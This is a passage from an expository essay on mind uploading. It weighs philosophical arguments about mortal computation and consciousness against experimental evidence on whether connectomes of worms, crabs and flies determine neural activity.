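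Thompson didn't design the circuit. A program started with 50 random strings and loaded each one onto the real chip. It then played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst, $i_t$. The string's score was

$$F = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the bursts at 1 and 10 kilohertz. Thompson set the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit that only passed its input through would score zero. The program kept the best string and made 49 new ones by mixing and mutating the higher-scoring strings, with an average of 2.7 mutations in each. It then tested the new set and repeated the process. The score depended only on the output, so a circuit could use any physical property of the silicon that helped.

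After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did the task perfectly. Only 32 of the 100 cells contributed. Some of these had no path of connections to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but made errors when he warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C.

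When Thompson loaded the same 1,800 bits into a different corner of the same chip, the circuit's score fell by about 7%. It also did worse on a second chip of the same model. Engineers later simulated the circuit's logic with many different delays and rebuilt the circuit from separate components, but neither version could do the task. They found that the real circuit goes completely still while its input is high, yet within 200 billionths of a second after the input ends, it reacts to how long the input lasted. Their best guess was that some stray part of the chip slowly gained or lost charge while the input was high.

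The copied 6502 processor ran its old games because its designers had made every transistor behave as a clean switch. Thompson's circuit had known wiring and settings and a textbook rule for every part, but copies of it still failed because those rules left out side effects that the circuit relied on. Hanson expects evolution to have kept such side effects out of the brain's signals, but the artificial evolution in Thompson's experiment made use of them.

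The brain may be less sensitive to physical details than Thompson's circuit, which evolved in one place on one chip. Thompson expected that evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, would stop them from relying on the quirks of any one chip. A similar requirement applies to genes, since the same genes have to build working brains in many different bodies, but what a person learns only has to work in the brain that learned it.

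The circuit was also easy to repair. Another string from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new corner, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. At five seconds a test, those generations take about seven hours, compared with two to three weeks for the original run. But the repair depended on being able to score the circuit's performance, and the equivalent for a copied person would be extensive recordings of what the original did.

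### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, introduced the term "mortal computation" in 2022 for learning that uses unknown properties of a particular piece of hardware. The learned values are useful only on that hardware, so the computation "dies with the hardware", a phrase quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024). Ordinary software is immortal in this sense, because any suitable computer can run it.

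Suppose that a connection on an analogue chip multiplies its input by a learned weight $w$, and that the chip also multiplies it by a factor $g$, which varies from chip to chip:

$$\text{output} = g \times w \times \text{input}$$

If the task needs an output equal to the input and this chip's $g$ is 0.8, learning will settle on a weight of 1.25. This doesn't require measuring $g$, because learning just raises the weight until the output is right. An engineer who copies the weight to a chip where $g$ is 1.1 gets an output 37.5% too strong. A simulation that uses the textbook value of 1 gives an output 25% too strong, even though the weight was copied exactly.

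Synapses presumably also adapt to the particular cells they connect. If so, a simulation using a standard neuron model would produce the wrong activity even if the scan had measured every synaptic strength correctly.

A simulation that includes both the weight and the chip's own $g$ gives the right answer. Mortality of this kind is therefore an obstacle only to someone who copies the learned values without also measuring the hardware. Hinton describes another solution in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). A younger machine can learn to mimic the older one's outputs, although he calls this kind of education slow and painful. Lo-fi uploading would use this method.

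Some writers use "mortal computation" in a stronger sense. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) defines it as information processing that is inseparable from the physical material that carries it out. Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton that roughly match this difference. The weaker is that a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that no outside programmer fully knows, and the stronger is that it uses physical properties beyond anything a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a digital computer) does. The weaker reading is enough for Thompson's circuit and the example of the two chips.

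Kleiner also offers a proof that consciousness can't be an ordinary program. Suppose that feeling pain means performing one particular computation. Every creature that feels pain must then be able to perform it. An ordinary program is built from a processor's basic instructions, so anything that can run the program can carry out those instructions. Some animals feel pain but can't carry out a processor's instructions, so the computation can't be an ordinary program.

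The same reasoning would show that addition isn't a program, because a mechanical adding machine can add but can't carry out a laptop's instructions. The natural reply is that both machines add, by different steps. A functionalist, who thinks that a mental state depends on its role and not on what it is made of, can say the same of a brain and its copy. Kleiner accepts that ordinary computers may be able to realise mortal computations.

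Another argument, from Seth, is that brains run on too little power for the constant error correction that separates software from hardware, so whatever they compute is probably mortal. This is a good reason to expect the brain to be more like Thompson's circuit than like a 6502, but it doesn't show that a computer with much more electricity couldn't simulate the brain. Seth replies that such a simulation would perform a different computation from the brain's and that nobody could guarantee it was exact. No model of a brain is exact, though, so whether the simulation would behave like the brain depends on how large its errors are and whether small ones grow.

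Hinton himself thinks digital computation is probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge, and he doesn't treat their mortality as an advantage. According to Seth, he also believes that conscious machines already exist.

### The price of including everything

The practical dispute is over how many physical effects a copy would have to include. In the comments below *Is the mind a program?*, EuanMcLean (2024) argues that each omitted effect may be unimportant, but there are so many that at least one probably matters. Including one effect can also require including others. For example, ATP, the molecule that carries energy around cells, spreads through a neuron at a speed that depends on electromagnetic fields, ion channels and heat.

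Seth Herd, who reports 23 years of work in computational neuroscience, answers that a brain that depended on all this would be very unreliable, because people would lose consciousness in a magnetic field or whenever the salts in their blood were slightly out of balance. The point about magnets is fair, since people stay awake and talk inside MRI scanners. Brains therefore tolerate some large disturbances, which is good evidence that not every detail matters, but this doesn't establish which details a copy can leave out for years while it goes on learning.

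Researchers can now measure part of this. Let $X_t$ be the full physical state of a system at time $t$, and let $Y_t$ be a simpler description of it, such as which neurons are firing. The simpler description is "informationally closed" if

$$I(X_t;\, Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t) = 0$$

This means that once $Y_t$ is known, the extra detail in $X_t$ does not improve predictions of $Y_{t+1}$. Engineers build ordinary computers so that this holds for their 0s and 1s. It does not hold for the logic diagram of Thompson's circuit, because knowing the temperature improves the prediction. Seth, who helped to develop such measures, expects brains to be partly or wholly unclosed. Applying the measures to recordings of living tissue could show how much a model loses by including only neurons and spikes.

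### Storms and calculators

Suppose someone builds a digital copy of a brain that behaves exactly as the original would. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle famously argued that we shouldn't expect such a copy to think or feel, just as we don't expect a computer simulation of a rainstorm to get anyone wet.

Seth argues that simulating something creates it only if the thing is itself a computation. A simulation of a storm, however detailed, produces no rain inside the weather office's computers. People who hope to survive by being uploaded as simulations therefore have to assume that consciousness is a computation, and Seth thinks they tend to assume it without noticing.

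Functionalists reply with examples of simulations that do what the original does. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply, and that people can play the game *Adventure* on a simulated Atari. Seth agrees about calculators. The two sides disagree about whether an experience is more like a sum, which a simulation can produce, or more like rain, which it can't, and neither example resolves this.

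Some cases fall between sums and storms, and these may be closer to minds. Seth uses an example from the cognitive scientist Tim van Gelder, the governor that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two heavy balls swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which closes a valve and cuts the steam. The device calculates nothing, and Seth takes it to show that a system can do its job without computing. But an electronic controller connected to the same valve would also really regulate the engine, because regulating depends on how the valve responds to the speed. Unlike a simulated storm, which could never wet anyone, a simulated brain connected to a body could likewise have a real effect by steering it.

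Seth largely accepts this for intelligence, which he describes as mainly about doing things. A sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligent behaviour may count as intelligence. The storm argument is therefore about experience, and gives little reason to doubt that a copy could reason, plan or remember names.

Seth also sees a contradiction in hoping to upload oneself using an extremely detailed model. He argues that if a brain's fine detail matters, that suggests something other than computation matters. The simulation of the 6502 chip is a counterexample, because it had to follow the voltage on every wire to get the chip's computations right. Brain modellers may likewise need detail because they don't know which details the brain's computations depend on.

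Another reply is that a simulated person would feel wet in a simulated storm. Seth rejects it because it assumes that simulated people have feelings. The philosopher Ned Block makes the same complaint about Chalmers's thought experiment of gradually replacing neurons, which he says assumes that the material doesn't matter. But comparing a mind to a storm also makes an assumption, that experience is a physical product like rain.

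### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed, gives a specific reason why a program might not be enough. It holds that a system's experience depends on how its physical parts affect one another, especially on how much the whole does beyond what the parts would do separately.

Two units, each either on or off, can be set up in two ways. In one, each unit copies the other at every step. In the other, each unit copies itself. In both setups, knowing the state of both units gives two bits of information about their next state. The two setups differ when the units are considered separately.

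| Rule | Bits from the pair together | Bits from each unit about itself, added up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies the other | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each unit copies itself | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The difference is roughly integrated information as defined in an early version of the theory, and only the pair that copy each other have any. The current theory uses a more complex measure, but it still compares the whole system with the system cut into parts.

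A laptop can simulate the integrated pair by storing two bits and swapping them at each step, but the stored bits affect each other only through a processor, which has the same physical wiring whatever program it runs. According to the theory, any experience the laptop had would depend on that wiring, so even a perfect simulation of a human brain might involve almost no experience. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, a supporter of the theory, uses it to argue against mind uploading, according to Last Minute Lecture's study guide *Chapter 10*. But the theory doesn't require living tissue, so a chip whose parts physically affected one another as neurons do could in principle be conscious.

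Few theories of consciousness are this exact, but the exactness creates problems. A researcher has to compare all the possible ways to cut a system to find its weakest point. There are about 10⁹⁰ ways to divide even the 300 neurons of *C. elegans* into two groups, so nobody can calculate the full measure for a brain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that some simple grids of logic gates would count as more conscious than people. Supporters have accepted that such grids could be conscious, but many others see this implication as a reason to reject the theory.

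### Views that tie consciousness to life

Seth's own proposal is a form of biological naturalism, Searle's term. In Seth's version, only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. His argument begins with perception, which he takes to be the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. The brain makes similar guesses about the state of the body, mainly to keep quantities such as blood oxygen within safe limits. Emotions and moods are how this regulation feels. Each cell also works to stay alive, constantly rebuilding itself and maintaining its boundary. Seth connects these processes through the free energy principle, a mathematical theory on which living things persist by keeping their sensory signals close to what they predict. A computer simulating all this wouldn't be keeping itself alive.

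Seth says that this is a minority view and that he has no conclusive argument for it. The link between emotion and regulating the body is plausible for animals, but it is harder to see why the regulation has to involve living matter. A simulated body could also have an oxygen level that the simulated brain had to maintain. Seth would answer that nothing is really at risk in such a body. The question is then again whether simulating a brain is like simulating a storm, which makes nothing wet, or like simulating a calculator, which still does arithmetic.

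In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher known for his work on animal minds, welcomes biological naturalism but thinks Seth has chosen the wrong foundation for it. He argues that animals act to get things done, whether or not this makes their sensations more predictable. A male funnel-web spider could avoid surprises by staying in its den, but it has to go out to mate. A coral releases its eggs and sperm into the sea and never finds out whether it chose the right moment, so choosing well can't make its later sensations more predictable.

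In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, Godfrey-Smith proposes that consciousness comes from electrical oscillations that move across cell membranes in living brains, and that artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce them. In a preprint of the article, Godfrey-Smith (2026) considers the possibility that these rhythms matter no more than the hum of an old computer, or that they help to keep brain activity under control without contributing to what anyone thinks or feels. He says it is not easy to show that they do more.

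If a brain rhythm changes when neurons fire, a model that leaves it out will get the firing wrong, but modellers can add it. Experience might instead require the physical oscillation itself. In that case, a computer that stores numbers describing the oscillation won't have experience, however well the copy behaves. Godfrey-Smith has also argued that these rhythms affect behaviour. According to Seth, Godfrey-Smith expects a brain with silicon parts to work and act differently, in which case Chalmers's perfect replacements could never exist.

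Other commentators doubt that life is the right dividing line. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and to the unexpected abilities of very simple systems. It concludes that people are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what can be conscious. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, complains that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property computers lack or why it matters.

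Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober have also argued that consciousness can probably arise in several kinds of material, but Schwitzgebel writes in *New Paper in Draft* that they disagree about whether computer chips are among them. Doubt about chips is sensible, because someone can believe in conscious aliens with an unfamiliar chemistry without believing that a program is conscious.

### Mortal computation applied to uploading

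In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* (2026), Wang Huaping, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, argues that consciousness is a mortal computation. Such a computation needs a constant flow of energy, depends on the particular structure and history of one system, and decays as that system wears out. Wang sees the same features in experience, which fades under deep anaesthesia as the brain's energy use falls, always belongs to one particular subject, and breaks down in disease and death.

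Wang concludes that uploading poses a dilemma. If the upload isn't conscious, its survival is worth nothing to the person who was scanned. If it is conscious, its consciousness depends on its own hardware and history, and so belongs to the upload rather than to that person.

The supporting evidence is thin. A computer also needs a constant supply of energy and eventually wears out, so Wang has to explain why the brain's way of doing these things produces experience. The fall in energy use under anaesthesia fits a computational theory equally well, because a brain that is processing less should use less energy. Hinton argued that learned values may not work on different hardware, which doesn't imply that an experience can't occur on different hardware.

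The second half of the dilemma applies to biological copies as well as digital ones. If consciousness belongs to one system with one history, then a copy made of living cells, identical to the original molecule for molecule, would also be an "it". Wang's conclusion there rests more on a view about personal identity than on anything digital hardware lacks.

Wang anticipates the objection that living brains constantly replace their own material. He replies that in ordinary turnover the brain repairs itself and so maintains its individual organisation, whereas engineers who fit artificial parts replace that self-repair with an outside process. This is a real difference, but Wang doesn't explain how much outside repair a person could survive. People already live with implants that stimulate parts of their brains, and few people think the implants have turned them into someone else.

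### What a behavioural test could settle

| Claim | Could testing the copy's behaviour bear on it? |
|---|---|
| The brain relies on fields, gases or other effects that the model leaves out | Yes. Researchers can run the copy with and without the effect and compare both with the animal. |
| What a brain has learned won't work on other hardware | Yes. The copy should lack the animal's memories and skills, or have distorted versions of them. |
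| Including enough detail would cost too much | Partly. Tests can show how much detail the copy needs, but not what computing power will cost. |
| Experience depends on physical causal structure | No. Integrated information theory allows two systems to behave identically and differ in experience. |
| Experience requires life | No, if the copy behaves as the living animal would. |
| A conscious upload would be someone else | No. The upload and the original would both claim to be the same person. |

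Experiments on people can favour one theory of consciousness over another, because people can report what they experience. To apply the better-supported theory to a digital copy, researchers would have to assume that it also holds for systems unlike any they had tested.

Asking the copy whether it is conscious wouldn't help, since an accurate copy of someone who says they are conscious will say so too. Asking a person with a partly artificial brain wouldn't help either. Suppose surgeons replaced a patient's visual cortex with a chip. If the patient complained that colours looked pale, the chip would have changed the patient's behaviour, so it wouldn't have fully copied what the tissue did. If the patient reported no change, Seth could answer that a chip with the right outputs would produce the same report whether or not the patient still saw colours.

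## Does the wiring diagram determine what a brain does?

The argument against relying on a scan alone depends on the claim that one wiring diagram is compatible with many patterns of activity. A circuit of two neurons is enough to show how.

Suppose that two neurons excite each other. Left alone, each neuron's activity would fade with a time constant of 100 milliseconds, which means that it would fall to about 37% of its starting level in that time. But each neuron also receives the other's activity, multiplied by a gain $g$. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two activity levels and $\tau$ is 100 milliseconds, then

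$$\tau\frac{dr_1}{dt} = -r_1 + g\,r_2, \qquad \tau\frac{dr_2}{dt} = -r_2 + g\,r_1$$

Adding the two equations gives a rule for the shared activity, $S = r_1 + r_2$:

$$\tau\frac{dS}{dt} = -(1-g)\,S$$

The shared activity therefore fades with a time constant of $100/(1-g)$ milliseconds.

| Gain, $g$ | Time constant | Shared activity left after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 second | 0.7% |
| 0.96 | 2.5 seconds | 14% |
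| 0.98 | 5 seconds | 37% |
| 1.00 | never fades | 100% |
| 1.02 | grows instead of fading | 272%, and still rising |

The wiring is identical in every row. The gain depends on how many synapses join the neurons, how strong each synapse is, and how readily the receiving neuron responds. A connectome gives only the number of synapses. If 50 synapses in each direction produce a gain of 0.96, making each synapse 2% stronger doubles how long the pair can hold a signal. Making each 5% stronger causes the activity to keep growing until something else stops it.

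Some circuits are less sensitive. In a circuit with a gain of 0.30, making the synapses 2% stronger would lengthen the time constant only from 143 to 144 milliseconds. The missing numbers matter more the closer a circuit is to the tipping point, and the connectome doesn't show how close it is either.

### Wiring and signals in the worm

John White and colleagues published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, so researchers have had forty years to turn it into a working model. Davy Deng, who studies the worm at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's collection of opinions that nobody has emulated its brain activity, and concludes that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information. The failure could have other causes, such as how few people have worked on the problem. Comparing the wiring with the signals that pass between the worm's neurons is more informative.

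Randi, Sharma and colleagues made that comparison in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They engineered worms whose neurons became active under purple light and glowed when active. Every 30 seconds, they aimed a laser at a single neuron for a fraction of a second and watched how the other neurons in the head responded. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

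By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs were functionally connected, meaning that stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. Directly wired pairs were more likely to pass, so the wiring was informative. But for a large fraction of directly wired pairs, a second test showed that stimulating the first neuron had no appreciable effect on the second.

Signals also travel through intermediate neurons, so the number of synapses between two neurons is not a fair basis for predicting how one affects the other. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took connection strengths from the connectome, estimated from gene expression which connections excite and which inhibit, and made common assumptions about timing. Pairs with strong predicted responses did tend to respond more. Across all pairs, however, the simulation's predictions matched the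 measured responses less well than predicting the average response for every pair would have.

They then had a computer choose the strength and sign of every wired connection to best fit the measurements, without adding any connections. The agreement improved but was still poor. Wrong synaptic strengths therefore can't fully explain the mismatch, although the fit relied on simplifying assumptions that may also have been wrong.

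Part of the explanation is that some signals don't use the wiring. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides and some other slow-acting chemicals. The signals in these worms matched the wiring better, though still not well. One example is RID, a neuron with only a few weak outgoing synapses. The simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. In normal worms all three responded strongly, but in the mutants the responses were weak or absent. Fifty-three pairs of neurons seemed to communicate only outside the wiring, and some of these signals arrived in less than a second.

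Neuropeptides can also reverse the apparent sign of a connection. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide. A modeller who went by the glutamate alone would wrongly treat this connection as inhibitory.

The experiment probably makes the wiring look somewhat less informative than it is. The engineered worms were unhealthy, crawling at a fifth of the normal speed or less, and Randi and colleagues held them still during the recordings. Responses for the same pair of neurons also varied between trials and between worms, sometimes in sign, which limits how well any fixed model could fit the data. Neuropeptides may matter less for fast signalling in larger brains, because they spread by diffusion and would have further to travel.

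*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, a later study, models a core group of the worm's neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. The researchers stimulated each simulated neuron in turn and compared the results with Randi and colleagues' map. With no stimulus, the model settled into a state that favours moving forwards, a bias that other researchers have also found in the worm's network. But the model was fitted to data as well as built from the wiring, so it is not evidence that the wiring is enough.

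*Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes a simulation that relies more heavily on the connectome. Its neurons fall into groups that tend to be active together, and these groups differ from the six communities other researchers found in the measured signals. The two sets of neurons don't match exactly, so the comparison is rough. The simulation also leaves out signalling outside synapses.

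### Many settings for one rhythm

A small circuit in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters makes three groups of neurons fire in turn, about once a second, to drive the muscles that filter food. Physiologists know its wiring well. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely the circuit's other properties must be set to produce this rhythm.

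They represented each group by a single model neuron and made five or six versions of each, with different mixtures of ion channels. They gave each connection a range of strengths and simulated every combination, which came to more than 20 million circuits. About a fifth of them fired in roughly the right pattern. About 450,000, a little over 2%, also matched the timing that physiologists had measured in real animals. The strengths of particular synapses varied widely among these circuits.

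This is an example of degeneracy, in which differently tuned systems produce the same output. Degeneracy makes copying a brain easier in one respect, because a modeller needs to find only one of many acceptable settings. But nearly 98% of the combinations failed the stricter test. Some of these had a connection set to zero, which amounts to different wiring, but the wiring plan still clearly doesn't guarantee the rhythm.

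Degeneracy also means that reproducing the rhythm doesn't reveal the animal's settings. Those settings matter when conditions change. According to *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), neurons that behave alike in isolation but have different internal properties can respond very differently to the same disturbance.

The pair of neurons that excite each other can show why. Suppose the gain is the connection's strength multiplied by the receiving neuron's excitability, and a drug adds 0.04 to the strength of every connection.

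| | Strength | Excitability | Gain before the drug | Gain with the drug | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 1.008 | activity runs away |
| Pair B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.992 | activity fades over 12.5 seconds |

Before the drug, the two pairs hold a signal for exactly the same time, and researchers could not tell them apart by recording how their activity fades. A copy with pair B's settings would seem to be an accurate copy of pair A until someone gave the drug to both the copy and the original. Hormones, fever and tiredness also change how neurons respond, so a copied brain would be disturbed in similar ways all the time.

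### Recording some of the neurons

If the wiring leaves many possibilities open, recordings of a living brain might rule most of them out. Nobody can record every neuron in a large brain, so the number of recordings needed matters. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this with artificial networks, where they could check the answer.

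They began with a "teacher" network that stood for the brain. A "student" network had the same wiring but not the teacher's other settings, such as the properties of individual neurons. They trained the student and then compared its activity with the teacher's.

When the student only had to perform the same task as the teacher, its internal activity often differed from the teacher's, even though the two networks had identical wiring. But when the student also had to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its other neurons came to match the teacher's too. According to the abstract of a talk on the work (World Wide, 2024), the theory can also identify which neurons are most worth recording.

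A few recordings can reveal so much partly because knowing the wiring removes most of the unknowns. A network of 1,000 neurons has up to a million possible connections. If their strengths are known and each neuron has two unknown properties, only 2,000 unknown numbers remain. Each recording also carries information about many neurons, because a neuron's activity depends on the cells that send it signals and on the cells that send signals to those.

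In the two-neuron circuit, recording either neuron is enough to work out the gain and the other neuron's activity. If the recorded activity takes 2.5 seconds to fall to 37% of its starting value, the gain must be 0.96. But the recording doesn't show how much of the gain comes from strong synapses and how much from excitable neurons, so it can't be used to predict the effect of the drug. Recordings are most useful for predicting what a brain does under conditions like those in which they were made.

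Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result supports both sides of the argument about uploading. It confirms that a connectome and a task can leave the internal activity undetermined, but it also suggests that the missing information may be much easier to collect than the number of neurons implies. However, their student network used the same kind of equations as the teacher and had a complete wiring diagram, advantages that no brain modeller has. Randi and colleagues had recordings of nearly every neuron in the worm's head, yet adjusting the wired connections to fit them still gave poor agreement. Recordings can supply missing numbers, but they don't make up for a kind of signal that the wiring diagram leaves out.

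### A fly brain made of identical neurons

The best evidence that wiring determines much of what a brain does comes from fruit flies. In the fly model by Shiu and colleagues, neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. The researchers tuned only one number, the effect per synapse, using the response of MN9, a neuron that lifts the base of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

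Scrambling the wiring made a large difference. With the real connection weights, the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every simulation. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights 100 times, those neurons activated MN9 in only one of the shuffled networks.

The model is often credited with an accuracy of over 90% because 91% of its 164 tested predictions agreed with experiments on flies. Most of the 164 were yes-or-no predictions about which neurons take part in feeding or grooming. The results for the main groups of feeding predictions were as follows.

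| Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ten cell types known to respond to sugar will respond | 10 of 10 |
| Whether stimulating each of these ten types will activate MN9, as it does in flies | 8 of 10 |
| Silencing five types that flies need for feeding will cut MN9's firing by over 20% | 3 of 5 |
| Whether stimulating each of 106 cell types will lift the proboscis | 101 of 106 |

The last group makes up most of the 164 predictions, and it is easy to score well on. Only 14 of the 106 cell types lifted the proboscis in real flies, so always predicting "no" would have been 87% accurate. The model was much more useful than that, since it found 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm. Its accuracy on the other predictions was 84%.

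None of these figures measures how closely the model's activity matches a fly's. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, and they prefer to interpret broad differences between conditions. Each simulation also lasted only one second. The figures are evidence that wiring shows which neurons belong to a pathway, but they provide little evidence about whether the whole simulated brain would behave like a fly's for an hour.

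Some of the model's successful predictions could not have been made by counting synapses alone. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming. One group makes 103 synapses with it and the other makes 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1 strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. Someone going only by the synapse counts might have expected both groups to activate it. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, but nobody has yet tested this explanation in a fly.

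The results are also fairly robust. When Shiu and colleagues made every synapse 30% weaker or stronger and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell to 85% or 88%. These pathways seem to be far from a tipping point like the one in the two-neuron example.

Mistaking inhibitory connections for excitatory ones reduced the model's accuracy more. In flies, glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons, but in the model it always inhibits. When it always excited instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false alarm rate among the 106 cell types rose from 1% to 16%.

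Two of the failures have likely causes. The model got a cell type called Phantom wrong, probably because Phantom works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model also missed the importance of another cell type, Usnea. When Shiu and colleagues blocked a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea alone, flies fed as poorly as if Usnea had been silenced, which suggests that Usnea acts through neuropeptides. The researchers expect the model to do badly wherever neuromodulation or signalling outside synapses is important, and say the worm results are consistent with this.

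### A visual system trained to detect motion

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Each type has its own time constant and resting voltage, shared by all its neurons, and each kind of connection between types has its own synaptic strength. This leaves 734 unknown parameters, compared with more than a million if the wiring were not known.

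They found these numbers by training the network to estimate how things were moving in scenes from an animated film, assuming that the real circuit also estimates motion. The training used no recordings of neurons, and they repeated it 50 times from different starting points.

The ten best-performing networks predicted a lot about real flies. Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Experimenters had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the typical prediction across the ten networks was right for all 32. The networks also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the fly's main motion detectors, and predicted that the cells feeding into them are not sensitive to the direction of motion.

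Accurate predictions required both the wiring and training on the task. With the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the networks still predicted most preferences for brightening or dimming, but predicted sensitivity to direction poorly. Training on the task didn't make up for knowing only which types of cell connect, without the detailed pattern of connections between individual neurons. Predictions also became poor when the researchers gave all excitatory types the same properties and did the same for inhibitory types. The differences between cell types therefore seem to matter in this circuit, unlike in Shiu and colleagues' feeding pathways.

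Even the wiring and the task together didn't always produce a single result. In a real fly, the motion detector called T4c responds to upward movement, but the 50 trained networks fell into three clusters.

| What T4c responds to in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Upward movement, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Downward movement | 5.316 |
| No particular direction | 5.357 |

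The networks in which T4c preferred the wrong direction of motion had an error only 0.4% higher than the correct ones. They could perform almost as well because Mi4 and Mi9, two kinds of cell that feed into T4c, had swapped their preferences for brightening and dimming. Someone judging the networks only by how well they detected motion would have had little reason to choose the correct ones.

One measurement was enough to resolve this. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the networks in which T4c preferred upward movement, Mi4 and Mi9 also had the right preferences in those networks. This is what we would expect from Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory, and here it worked with the wiring of a real brain.

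Lappalainen and colleagues suggest that the method works partly because the fly's neurons are sparsely connected, which leaves fewer ways to perform the task. They tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, giving a second network the first one's wiring but not its connection strengths. The activity of matching neurons had a typical correlation of 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80% did. When the second network was also given a noisy estimate of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every level of sparsity. Synapse counts provide some information about connection strength, but synapse size is only a partial guide to it.

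Wiring can also suggest what unfamiliar cells are for. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) uses the connections of six visual cell types to predict that they detect the orientation of edges. These predictions are hypotheses for experimenters to test, so they don't yet show how often such interpretations of a connectome are correct.

### Three neurons for walking

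In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese and colleagues (2025) simulated 4,604 neurons from the fly's nerve cord, which plays a role similar to that of the human spinal cord. When they stimulated one neuron that carries commands down from the brain, the motor neurons began to fire rhythmically. They then removed neurons until only the 148 needed for the rhythm were left: the stimulated neuron, 144 motor neurons and three others.

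Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) tested this circuit more thoroughly in *ApproxBrain*. They ran each version with 32 new sets of randomly chosen neuron properties and scored the rhythm in each run from 0 to 1, counting 0.5 or higher as a pass.

| Neurons kept | Average loss of score | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulated and motor neurons only | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| The same, plus the three | 0.017 | 32 of 32 |
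| The same, with any one of the three missing | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| The same, with three random neurons instead | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| The same, plus the three and a particular fourth | 0.0004 | 32 of 32 |

This is good evidence that wiring can matter more than the exact properties of neurons, at least in this model. The rhythm persisted under 32 random settings as long as the three neurons were present. Replacing any of them with its counterpart on the other side of the body stopped the rhythm, even though the two cells are of the same type. Most random settings failed in the crab circuit, but that study used a more demanding test. A circuit had to reproduce the timing of a real animal's rhythm, whereas here it only had to produce a clear rhythm.

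The number of neurons that seem necessary also depends on the test. With a slightly looser tolerance, the fourth neuron can replace one of the original three. Mahdavi and colleagues also searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of two tasks. One required a strong average rhythm, and the other required at least half the usual share of motor neurons to be rhythmic. Not counting the required neurons, the two circuits they found contained 11 different neurons between them, and only three were in both.

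The reduced circuit also reportedly loses the full model's ability to change the speed of its rhythm when the stimulation changes. A fly with this circuit could perhaps walk, but it couldn't adjust its pace in the normal way. Neurons that look unnecessary for a behaviour may therefore be needed to control it.

In a separate simulation of a male fly's complete nervous system, Mahdavi and colleagues removed 62,844 neurons chosen by a search program. This reduced the match with the intact simulation's motor response by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the same number at random reduced it by 0.73 on average. So a model may be able to produce nearly the same motor response without many of its neurons, but only if the right ones remain.

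All these tests compare one simulation with another. Mahdavi and colleagues say that a circuit sufficient in the model may not be sufficient in a fly, and they call the walking test circular because the original researchers found the circuit using the same simulator and goal. Testing whether the three neurons matter in a fly requires silencing them in a living fly.

### Why flies may flatter the method

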